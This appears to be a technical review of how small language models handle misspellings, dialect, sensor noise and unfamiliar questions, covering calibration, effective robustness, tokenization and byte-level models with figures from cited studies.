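# Robustness of Small Language Models to Distribution Shift, Dialect and Sensor Noise

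## What is a small language model, and what counts as robust behaviour?

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. A small language model has fewer than about 10 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and can run on a phone, a laptop or a single modest graphics card. Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its input differs from what its developers trained and tested it on. For example, people misspell words, write in dialect, mumble into cheap microphones and ask about things that no training text covered. A small model often processes such inputs without a larger model or a person checking the result.

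Researchers do not agree on how large a "small" language model can be. Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Scale*, sets the limit at 10 billion parameters. Chen and Varoquaux (2024), in *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era*, reject any fixed threshold. They consider BERT, an older model with 110 million parameters, small compared with an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which is small compared with GPT-4. They list other surveys that cover models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters, or 1 to 8 billion. A limit of 10 billion includes both ranges, but it is still a convention.

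### Parameters, tokens and training

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model receives these numbers rather than letters. Google's Gemma 4 family of models has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*). A common word usually gets its own token, while a rare or misspelled word tends to be split into fragments. Where no fragment fits, the tokenizer can use single bytes, which lets it encode any string. For example, "tomorrow" might be one token, and "tomorow" might be two or three that seldom appeared next to each other in the training text.

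In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of repetitions, the parameters come to encode grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Small models are also pretrained on a great deal of text. For example, Liquid AI, which makes models for vehicles, phones and other devices, pretrained its LFM2.5 models of about 1 billion parameters on 28 trillion tokens, up from 10 trillion for the previous generation.

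A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training, adapts it to a particular task or to what people want from an assistant. Chen and Varoquaux cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples was enough to produce a well-behaved assistant. Apple combines fine-tuning on example answers with several stages of reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good answers instead of supplying them.

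Both training stages affect how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs, meaning those poorly represented in its training data. Pretraining largely determines which spellings, dialects and facts the model has been exposed to. Fine-tuning influences whether it guesses, hedges or declines when an input is unfamiliar. The Gemma Team added examples of hedging and refusal to the fine-tuning data and found better scores on tests of factual accuracy, with no loss elsewhere. Better scores do not establish that the model refuses the questions it would otherwise have got wrong, which is harder to achieve.

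### Current models and where they run

Gemma 4 includes two models built for phones and similar devices, E2B and E4B, which Google DeepMind lists at 2.3 and 4.5 billion "effective" parameters. The full counts are 5.1 and 8 billion because both models carry large tables of numbers for each token, which the device only looks up. Both accept text, images and audio. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.5 in sizes of 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters in March 2026. The smallest open model it had listed from the next two generations by August has 27 billion. Apple's AFM 3 Core, announced in June 2026, has 3 billion parameters and runs on Apple devices.

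Some recent mixture-of-experts models are hard to classify as small or large because they store many parameters but use only a few for each token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B holds about 25 billion parameters and activates 3.8 billion. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced keeps 20 billion in a device's flash storage and loads between 1 and 4 billion into working memory, depending on the request. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes another such model, with 35 billion parameters in total, as designed for local deployment. All three exceed 10 billion parameters in total and so fall outside the definition, but they need about as much computation as a small model and are candidates for the same devices.

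Memory explains much of the appeal of smaller sizes. At 16 bits per parameter, E2B's weights need 4.6 gigabytes for text alone, and Google's compressed version needs 0.8. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 needs 64 gigabytes, and still 19.2 after compression, more than most phones have. (Compression has effects of its own on robustness, which a later section takes up.)

Wang writes that cost, delay and privacy keep large models out of many applications. A model that runs on the user's device avoids the fee for a remote server and the wait for its reply, works without a connection, and can keep the user's messages, photographs and voice on the device. On its *Gemma 4* page, Google DeepMind advertises E2B and E4B as able to run completely offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi and Jetson Nano, two cheap single-board computers. Chen and Varoquaux counted monthly downloads from Hugging Face,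 the main public repository of open models, in September 2026 and found that smaller models remained highly popular.

Small models have also improved quickly, which matters when reading studies of older ones. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, E2B scores 43.4%, against 42.4% for the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model. The comparison is slightly tilted in E2B's favour, since it reasons step by step before answering and the older model did not. The gap within a generation is still wide, with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scoring 84.3% on the same test. These figures are clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered questions. Google DeepMind's model card gives no matching scores for the same questions with typing errors, or for the same recordings with traffic noise, so a buyer cannot tell from it how much accuracy E2B would lose under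 those conditions.

### Four kinds of unexpected input

A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model was trained or tuned on and those it receives in use. Four kinds matter most for small models, and they require different responses.

**Altered spelling or wording.** A user might type "whats the boilng pont of water", which has the same meaning and the same right answer as the correctly spelled question. Researchers call such a change a perturbation when they make it on purpose to test a model.

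**Dialect.** A speaker of Irish English writes "I'm after taking my tablets", meaning "I have just taken my tablets". A model that handles only standard American or British usage might interpret this as a wish to take them and reply with advice on the dose. The sentence follows a regular grammatical rule of Irish English, but the training data may include few examples of it.

**Sensor noise.** A microphone, camera or scanner adds errors before the model gets the input. For example, if someone asks for a fifteen-minute timer while an extractor fan is running, the speech recogniser might write "fifty". The text looks normal, so a language model that receives only the text has no sign of the error. E2B and E4B take in audio more directly, through a component that turns sound into numbers the language model can use, so their input can in principle keep some trace of the noise.

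**Questions outside the model's knowledge.** Gemma 4's pretraining data stop in January 2025. If a user asks an offline copy who won the 2026 football World Cup, pretraining cannot have supplied the answer. Cleaning up the input would not help, because the question is already clear and in standard English.

Real inputs mix these freely. A dialect speaker in a noisy car may ask about a road that opened last month.

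Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, offer a formal definition that covers most of this ground. Write *f* for the model, X for an original input with right answer Y, and X′ for the altered input with right answer Y′. The aim is to choose the model's parameters so as to keep the following sum small even under the worst alteration allowed:

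L(f(X), Y) + α · L(f(X′), Y′) + β · d(f(X), f(X′))

L measures how wrong an answer is, and d measures how far apart two answers are. The first two terms penalise errors before and after the change, and the third penalises inconsistency between the two answers. The weights α and β set how much each term counts. Consistency is of little use without accuracy, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions scores perfectly on the third term. It is the wrong goal if the alteration changes the meaning, say from "safe for adults" to "safe for infants", because a good model then has to change its answer.

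Zhang and colleagues require a model to still give the original answer when a prompt is misspelled or otherwise noisy. If an input is far from the training data, they accept either the right answer or "NotKnown", a refusal to answer. This allowance is sensible and should arguably extend to sensor noise, because a blurred label may no longer show the number the user asked about. But a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would meet the requirement for inputs far from the training data, so any useful measure of robustness has to count how often a model answers as well as how often it is right.

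### Measuring confidence and abstention

Abstention means declining to answer. To abstain at the right times, a system needs a confidence score that rises and falls with the chance that its answer is correct. This score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, from a figure the model writes in its output, or from a separate program.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence, commonly ten bands of ten percentage points each, and compares average confidence with accuracy inside each group:

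ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over the groups, and a perfect score is zero. For each group b, n(b) is the number of answers, acc(b) is the share that are right, and conf(b) is the average confidence of all the answers.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every right answer received higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

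Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and states 90% confidence every time. All the answers fall into one confidence group, so ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. If a developer replaces every stated 90% with 60%, ECE drops to 0 and the model is perfectly calibrated. But AUROC stays at 0.5, because right and wrong answers still have the same confidence and no threshold can separate them. With a 50% threshold the system answers every question and makes 40 errors, and with a 70% threshold it answers none.

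Coverage and selective risk describe that choice. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. This model can have either 100% coverage at 40% risk or 0% coverage.

The correction was still worth making. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as asking the user to clarify, answering is the better choice only when the chance of error is below one in five, meaning confidence above 80%. With a stated confidence of 90% but an accuracy of 60%, the model will answer every time and do an average harm of 0.4 × 5 = 2, twice that of asking. With the corrected confidence of 60%, it will always ask, which is safer, but users would soon give up on an assistant that never answers without asking for clarification.

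The opposite failure also occurs. If a model states 99% confidence in its 60 right answers and 95% in its 40 wrong ones, a threshold of 97% removes every error while keeping 60% coverage, and AUROC is a perfect 1. But ECE is about 0.37 with the usual ten bands, and a user who trusted the answers given with 95% confidence would be wrong every time.

Averages can also hide a shift. If 50 of the 100 questions are in standard English and 50 are in a dialect, the model might get 40 of the first group right and 20 of the second. With a uniform confidence of 60%, ECE over the whole set is still 0, though the model is underconfident by 20 points on standard English and overconfident by 20 on the dialect. If its confidence were instead 80% on standard English and 40% on the dialect, ECE would stay at 0 and AUROC would rise to about 0.71. A confidence threshold of 50% would then halve coverage and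 cut selective risk from 40% to 20%, but only by turning away every dialect speaker, a harm that neither ECE nor AUROC measures.

### Failing gracefully

No model will be right on every input, so robust behaviour depends partly on how the model fails. The system first has to detect that an input is unfamiliar. This can be hard, as in the example of the fan and the timer, where the mistaken "fifty" looks no stranger than the correct "fifteen".

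Once a model detects that its interpretation of an input may be wrong, it needs a better option than guessing. It can abstain, ask the user, or defer to a person or a larger model. One short question would resolve the uncertainty about the timer or the tablets (for the tablets, "Have you already taken them?"). Apple's family includes larger models on servers, so a connected phone can send them hard requests. A model on an offline Raspberry Pi can only ask, abstain or guess.

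The system must also avoid doing harm in the meantime. This is usually easy for a chatbot, because an unanswered question leaves the user no worse off, but someone asking about a suspected overdose needs to be directed to emergency help. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil cannot just stop responding when it fails to understand a command, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it will do with the pan.

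## Are small models more brittle than large ones, or only less accurate?

Suppose a large model answers 90% of the questions on a test correctly, but only 81% after someone adds typing errors to them. A small model falls from 60% to 52% on the same test. The small model loses 8 percentage points and the large one loses 9, so the small model is slightly more robust by this measure. But it is less robust when measured by relative drop, the loss divided by the clean accuracy, which is 13% for the small model and 10% for the large one.

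If each question has four choices, guessing scores about 25%. The large model started 65 points above that level and lost 14% of that margin, while the small model started 35 points above it and lost 23%. Measured by the relative increase in errors, the large model again looks more brittle. Its error rate nearly doubled, from 10% to 19%, while the small model's rose by a fifth, from 40% to 48%.

All four calculations are correct and useful for different purposes. A developer can use the loss in points to estimate how many extra failures to expect per hundred requests. The relative and chance-adjusted drops are closer to what people mean by brittleness, which is the share of a model's ability lost when the input changes. The loss in points is a poor guide to brittleness in weak models, because a model that already gets almost everything wrong can lose only a few points.

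### Accuracy along a line

Another approach is to compare a model with others of the same clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did this with a collection of 204 image-recognition models. They compared each model's accuracy on standard test images with its accuracy on shifted ones, and fitted a curve, β, through the models that had no special training for robustness. The curve gives the accuracy under shift that one would expect from a model's clean accuracy. Effective robustness is a model's distance above or below it:

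effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(clean accuracy)

In the example above, suppose most models with 90% clean accuracy score 83% on the misspelled questions, and most with 60% score 50%. The large model then scores 2 points lower than expected from its clean accuracy, and the small model 2 points higher, even though the small model's relative drop was greater.

A training method could get a positive score by lowering clean accuracy and leaving accuracy under shift unchanged, so a positive score alone does not make a method worth using. Taori and colleagues therefore also checked whether each method raised accuracy under shift. Few models passed both checks, and none by a wide margin.

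In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy under shift closely follows clean accuracy in many settings, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. This relationship held across model designs, training times and amounts of training data, but was weaker for medical images of tissue and some artificially altered pictures. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Finetuning* lists question-answering language models among the cases where the relationship holds. Most typing-error tests also alter their inputs artificially, however, so the relationship may be weaker for them.

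Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, applied the idea to model size, using BERT models with between 2 and 24 layers. Two models rarely have exactly the same clean accuracy, so they trained each size on progressively larger samples of data and interpolated between the results. This let them compare a large model trained on little data with a small one trained on more, at the same clean accuracy.

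At equal clean accuracy, larger BERT models handled new kinds of text better on average when judging whether a review was positive, but no better when deciding whether one sentence follows from another or finding answers in a passage. In one case the larger models had lower effective robustness. After training on single sentences, they scored higher than small models on other single sentences but no higher on full-length reviews. Even the largest BERT is small by today's standards, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but newer studies are just as mixed.

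### Larger Qwen models lose less when the tokens change

A tokenizer normally splits a given word into the same tokens every time, though other splits are possible. For example, "time" could be one token or two, "t" and "ime". In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, a study of 27 languages, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) gave models text split in other ways chosen at random and averaged the results over five draws. The letters stay the same, so a person would see no change.

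One test of the effect of size compared Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the last slightly too large to count as small. On MLQA, a question-answering test, the relative drop in accuracy fell from 14.65% for the 4B model to 10.84% for the 14B model. But every model lost roughly 7 points, so the relative drop shrank only because clean accuracy rose from 48% to 65%.

The results on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, are better evidence that size helps. All three models solved between 44% and 46% of the problems with normal tokens, but the relative drop shrank with model size from 21.09% to 16.21%, or in absolute terms from about 9 points to 7. The 8B and 14B models also had clean accuracies less than 2 points apart on each of two multiple-choice tests. The relative drop was smaller for the 14B model on both, at 7.5% against 9.0% on one test and 7.2% against 8.5% on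 the other.

The 4B results on those two tests are unusable because the model often failed to follow the instructions. On one test, its clean score was 26%, about chance level, and the unusual tokens raised it by more than a quarter.

At equal clean accuracy, the larger model was therefore only slightly more robust, despite being more than three times as large. Correctly spelled text split into unusual tokens is also rare in ordinary use, occurring mainly when developers change a tokenizer after training or an attacker tries to get around a model's safety training.

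### Frontier models also lose accuracy to typing errors

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) challenge the common assumption that scale removes this kind of sensitivity. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, with changes that included typing errors, missing small words, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt, and paraphrases. They then compared two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, with six openly downloadable models of 4 to 70 billion parameters.

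The typing errors were severe, giving each word about an even chance of being misspelled. A language model checked whether 2,400 of the questions with altered words still made sense. It found only five that had lost essential information, and its judgements matched those of human reviewers 94% of the time.

The table gives the results for typing errors. The last column assumes that guessing scores 25%, which is approximate because not every question has four choices.

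| Model | Clean accuracy | With typing errors | Points lost | Relative drop | Share of margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 4.3 | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 64.7% | 9.3 | 13% | 19% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 7.5 | 9% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 8.5 | 11% | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 9.3 | 12% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 7.5 | 11% | 18% |
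| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 7.1 | 11% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 9.3 | 21% | 50% |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial frontier models suffer drops comparable to those of open models, and GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B did both lose 9.3 points of accuracy. Relative to clean accuracy, however, the Llama model lost more (21%, against 13% for GPT-5), and its margin over guessing fell by about half. Within the Qwen3 family, the smaller models lost more by every measure in the table. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its score may understate its ability.

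How much accuracy a model loses also depends on the kind of alteration. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 8B have almost the same clean accuracy, but Claude lost half as many points as Qwen3 8B when prompts contained typing errors. With runs of extra spaces instead, Claude lost 6.5 points and Qwen3 8B only 1.2. Qwen3 8B lost 16.5 points when the prompt was put in quotation marks, more than twice as many as the 4B version. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Two at once could lower accuracy far more, by as much as 45% for Qwen3 8B on one test.

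Some of these losses probably have little to do with understanding the question. When the prompt contained worked examples as well as quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, far below what guessing would score. The scoring program accepted only answers inside a particular tag, and the model may have left out the tag on many questions it could have answered.

Romanou and colleagues also measured how often a model's answers flip between right and wrong across versions of the same question. If a model answers a share *p* of a question's versions correctly, the variance within that question is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero if the model gets every version right or every version wrong, and is highest, at 0.25, if it gets half of them right. The brittleness score is the average of this variance over all questions, divided by the total variance in the model's results. The score was roughly half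 for most of the open models, large and small, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures may be somewhat too high, because each model answered each version only once and randomness can also make an answer flip.

Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy, but it only slightly reduced the average drop under three of the most damaging alterations, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

### When weak models have little to lose

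*MGSM-Pro* (2026) reports opposite effects of size in two families of models. Xu, Uemura and colleagues took 248 school mathematics problems in nine languages and made five new versions of each, changing the names and numbers and sometimes adding an irrelevant sentence. For example, a problem about the eggs Janet sells might mention that her uncle brings her 41 apples every week. New numbers change the right answer, so these are new problems of the same kind and not perturbations in the strict sense.

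When test questions had new names, new numbers and an added irrelevant sentence, Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters lost 16.8, 16.9 and 17.0 points. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models lost 14.7 points at 20 billion parameters and 8.7 at 120 billion. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust in the Gemma family but more robust in the GPT-OSS family, and that something other than size, perhaps the training recipe, must explain the difference.

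Measuring the drop as a share of clean accuracy removes the conflict. From smallest to largest, the Gemma models lost 34%, 25% and 24%, and the GPT-OSS models lost 22% and 11%. By this measure, the larger models were more robust in both families.

The averages also combine languages in which the models' original accuracy was very different. In Twi, a language of Ghana, Gemma 3 4B solved only 4.4% of the original problems, so it could not have lost more than 4.4 points. In English, where all three Gemma models started above 85%, the 4B model lost 24 points, the 12B model 16 and the 27B model 18.

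*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and found no clear link between size and robustness. It introduced typing errors, doubled letters or missing letters into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, typing errors hurt the small Phi-3.5-mini most, lowering its score by 10.6%. But on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 lost 9.8% while Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly. Low starting scores may also have affected these results, because a model with 1 billion parameters probably scores close to guessing on MuSR, and random variation can then raise its score as easily as lower it.

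Kodavali and Singh found a clearer benefit from instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model to carry out requests. They changed the requirements in open-ended writing prompts, for example from two answers to four, and used a program to check whether the output complied. Scores fell by 2.85% on average. Instruction-tuned models held up better than versions without it, and Phi-4 did poorly despite being the largest model in the study.

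This result applies more to changed instructions than to noisy input, since the new prompts were spelled correctly. The study tested no model above 14 billion parameters, so it does not show how small models compare with much larger ones.

### One shifted test does not predict another

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, found that testing a model on one kind of altered input often fails to show how well it will cope with others. They took models from three families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on at most 128 examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Then they tested each model on seven other collections of sentence pairs.

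At many points during fine-tuning, they recorded how far each score was above or below the score predicted from the model's accuracy on the original task. These deviations are the model's effective robustness at successive stages of training. If robustness were a general property, a model that scored higher than predicted on one collection should tend to do so on the others.

For SmolLM 3B, gains on one collection generally came with gains on the others. Its deviations on RTE and PAWS, for example, had a correlation of 0.56 in one of the two fine-tuning set-ups. For OLMo2 7B the same correlation was −0.99, so gains on one nearly always came with losses on the other. It was −0.93 for OLMo2 13B and 0.29 for OLMo2 32B. Across all the models and collections, the correlations did not become stronger with model size.

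These figures describe changes during fine-tuning, and finished models might behave more consistently. But Brittlebench found a similar inconsistency in two finished models, with Claude Opus 4.5 handling typing errors better than Qwen3 8B but extra spaces worse. A good score on misspelled text is therefore weak evidence about dialect or noisy speech, which need separate tests.

### What remains at equal clean accuracy

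Romanou and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness, but their scores allow a rough estimate. A straight line fits the six open models' results for typing errors closely, and predicts a loss of 8 to 9 points across the whole range of clean accuracy. The three models with 32 or 70 billion parameters are 0.4 to 1.2 points above the line, and the three with 4 or 8 billion are 0.5 to 1.2 points below it. This suggests a real effect of size that is small compared with the 38-point range in clean accuracy, though six models from two families are too few to rule out chance.

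This and the Qwen3 results on unusual tokens suggest that small models are mainly less accurate than large ones, but also slightly more brittle at equal clean accuracy.

Differences between model families can be larger than differences between sizes. In the tests by Ghosh and Jyothi, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B had nearly the same average clean accuracy, 63.9% and 64.7%, but Llama's average relative drop was 23.8% and Qwen's was 11.4%. That 12-point gap is more than twice the largest improvement they found on any task between Qwen3 4B and 14B. Training data and tokenizers are likely reasons, which the next section examines.

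A newer small model can be more robust than an older large one. In the mathematics tests, Xu and colleagues changed the names and numbers in the problems and added an irrelevant sentence. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 51.8% to 27.7%, while Gemma 3 4B's fell from 48.9% to 32.1%. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM 3B and the older OPT 30B on the same task, and both scored 96% or 97% on it. SmolLM, a tenth of OPT's size, then did better on six of the seven other collections.

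The mathematics comparison needs some caution because the original problems have been public for years and may be in the training data. A model that has memorised some of the answers will score much lower on rewritten versions, even if it is robust to noise.

For someone choosing a model, accuracy on altered inputs matters more than the size of the drop. Qwen3 4B scored 66.4% on the Brittlebench questions with typing errors added, the same as Llama 3.3 70B scored without the errors.

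## Why would a smaller model cope worse with altered text?

Researchers have several explanations for why a small model might lose more of its ability than a large one when spelling or wording changes. It may have too few parameters to learn rare forms, or it may fail to reassemble words that the tokenizer has broken up. It may rely on superficial cues, or its training data may contain little informal text. A theorem about smooth functions also suggests that robustness needs extra parameters. The cause matters because developers can add missing data without enlarging the model, but added data cannot make up for a shortage of parameters.

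### Limited capacity

Training lowers a model's average error, so learning a common form helps more than learning a rare one. "Doctor" appears far more often than "doctro" in almost any collection of text. A model with few parameters should therefore learn common spellings, words and constructions first, and rare ones late or not at all. If so, a larger model trained on the same text should handle rare forms better.

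In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters in the same way and gave them very easy questions, such as naming the capital of France. All three answered at least 93% of the clean English questions correctly, so differences in clean accuracy hardly affect the comparison. When the questions contained typing errors, missing letters or scanning errors, the relative drop in accuracy was 20% for the smallest model, 15% for the middle one and 9% for the largest.

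Size did not help with every alteration. When text was written in decorative Unicode letters, such as letters inside circles, the 7B model lost 60% of its accuracy and the 300M model lost 57%. Averaged over all the alterations and languages, the three models lost 26%, 26% and 22%. Extra capacity can only help with forms that appear in the training text, and decorative letters may be too rare for a model of any size to learn.

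These results are good evidence that larger models cope better with typing errors, but they do not show why. The capacity explanation, that small models never learned the rare spellings, is still a conjecture. To test it directly, researchers would have to count how often each misspelling occurs in the training text and track when models of different sizes learn it.

### How a model processes "doctro"

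GPT-2's tokenizer turns "doctor" into one token and "doctro" into two, "doct" and "ro". For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers that it learned from the contexts where that token occurred. Swapping two letters therefore replaces the list for "doctor" with two different lists, and most words containing the token "ro" have nothing to do with medicine.

The model's layers then have to combine the pieces. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each position. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the process in Llama 2 7B by giving it correctly spelled words split in two. Some splits worked, leaving the model's internal state close to its state for the whole word, while others failed. They copied internal values from successful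 runs into failed ones to find which part made the difference.

In the second layer, attention carries a weak signal from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward network combines the two. When a successful and a failed word differed in their first piece, copying the attention output closed 53% of the gap between them. When they differed in their last piece, copying the feed-forward output closed 53%, while copying the attention output closed only 1%.

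A failed split can change what the model predicts. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama predicted continuations such as "technology", as it did for the whole word. When it was split into "advance" and "d", Llama predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". The most likely next token was the same as for the whole word in 78% of cases among the most successful fifth of splits, compared with 24% among the least successful fifth.

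Busigin and Pinter tested twelve models with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters and found no sign that the smaller ones needed more layers to reassemble words split into pieces. Three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, reached the same stage of reassembly at the same layer for words in two, three or four pieces. The number of layers depended instead on how a model represents word order. Models that encode the distance between tokens, such as Llama 2 and Gemma 2, needed 1 to 5 layers for two-piece words, while models that learn a separate code for each position, such as GPT-2, needed 5 to 10.

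A small model can finish reassembling characters into words as early as a larger one and still do it less well. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split whole questions into single characters and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a school science test.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
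| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 89.6% | 24.5 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92.3% | 6.7 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 2.3 | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | 33.7 | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 3.5 | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 35.8 | 40% |
| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | 83.5% | 58.4 | 70% |

Size made a large difference within the Qwen and Gemma families. Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B had almost the same clean accuracy, but the smaller model lost nearly four times as many points. This gap is much larger than the one between Qwen3 4B and 14B with random splits, so added size may help the smallest models most. Mistral 7B's loss of 70% shows that 7 billion parameters don't guarantee robustness.

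Yang and colleagues also checked, layer by layer, whether they could recover the original words from the model's internal states. Within a model family, the models that recovered more words in their early layers lost less accuracy. Erasing the recovered words from the early layers sharply reduced accuracy, but erasing them from late layers did little harm. This is good evidence that the models use the recovered words to answer.

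The link between word recovery and accuracy does not hold across model families. Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70% of the words at its best layer and Qwen2.5 7B only 54%, yet Llama lost far more accuracy. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that even in ordinary text, 23% of multi-token words could never be decoded from the hidden state at their last token. This would be consistent with a model that stores a limited set of word forms, though the decoding method may have missed some.

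All these experiments used correctly spelled words. A misspelling such as "doctro" poses a further problem, because joining its pieces still does not produce a word. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) inserted a random letter or digit into a dictionary definition, for example changing "a young swan" to "a youneg swan", and asked for the defined word ("cygnet"). They used only definitions that the model had answered correctly without the error. Gemma 2 2B still got 86% right, the 9B model 93% and the 27B model 95%. However, the comparison is biased against the 2B model, because the researchers put each error in the word that mattered most to that model.

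Tsuji and colleagues then looked for "typo neurons", units that respond more to misspelled words than to correct ones. Switching off 0.5% of the units in Gemma 2 2B lowered its accuracy by 13 points on misspelled definitions and by 16 points on clean ones, so these units probably help process words in general.

Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, so "doctro" breaks into the same pieces in a small Gemma 2 as in a large one. Tokenization alone therefore cannot explain why the small model copes worse. It can contribute only if the small model also has another weakness, such as being worse at working out the intended word from the pieces.

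### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary and processes text one byte at a time, so "doctro" is the same six bytes as "doctor" with the last two swapped. If unusual tokens cause much of the damage, a byte-level model should cope better with misspellings but have no advantage when whole words are missing.

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found this pattern in encoders, models that turn sentences into numbers so they can be compared. They gave one character-level encoder and three ordinary ones the same additional training. When they replaced 10% of characters at random, the character-level encoder kept 70% of its score on unaltered text, while the others kept 49% to 55%. When they removed 10% of words, all four kept 85% to 90%.

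The results for text-generating models are less clear. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about 1 billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. On English spelling and grammar errors, the byte-level model's relative drop in accuracy was 4%, against an average of 11%. On typing and scanning errors, its drop was 14%, barely below the average of 15%. The most robust model overall used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with a small English vocabulary that limits how many ways the same word can be split. Its average drop over all alterations was 17%, against 22% for the byte-level model, but it was less accurate than most of the models on unaltered text.

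Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size does, but in their results for English typing and scanning errors, the two seem to matter about equally. Among models of the same size, performance dropped by 10% to 19% depending on the tokenizer. With a fixed tokenizer, the drop ranged from 9% to 20% between the 7B and 300M models.

Byte-level models may also learn more from training on altered text. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models derived from Llama 3.2 3B on text that included words with spaces between the letters. The byte-level model's score on such text rose from 48.78 to 56.07. The token-based model stayed at 46.59 after ten passes through the training examples, which suggests that extra data cannot fix every weakness caused by a fixed vocabulary.

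According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), byte-level models still tend to lag behind ordinary ones in training efficiency and in accuracy on standard tasks. They also process longer sequences, such as six bytes for "doctor" instead of one token, which is a real drawback on a phone.

### Altering 5% of characters or 5% of tokens

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of damaging Wikipedia text, using GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 at 0.5 and 1.5 billion. The main measure was loss, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the actual next token. In the smallest GPT-2, altering 5% of characters raised the loss from 3.92 to 6.10, while replacing 5% of tokens with random ones raised it to only 4.81.

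Character errors look far more harmful than word errors at the same rate, but a rate per character is not comparable to a rate per word. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. About 23% of five-letter words are therefore altered, and the share is higher for longer words. To alter only 5% of five-letter words, the rate per character would have to be about 1%. Character errors also affect more tokens. In the tokenizers that Tao and colleagues tested, one character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

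A fairer comparison is with replacing 23% of whole words. Chan and colleagues did not test that rate, but the loss was 4.67 when they replaced 5% of words with random ones and 7.38 when they replaced 30%. Linear interpolation gives a loss of about 6.6 at 23%, higher than the 6.10 for altered characters. Random letters therefore probably do less harm than random words when the same share of words is damaged, as expected, since they leave most of each word intact.

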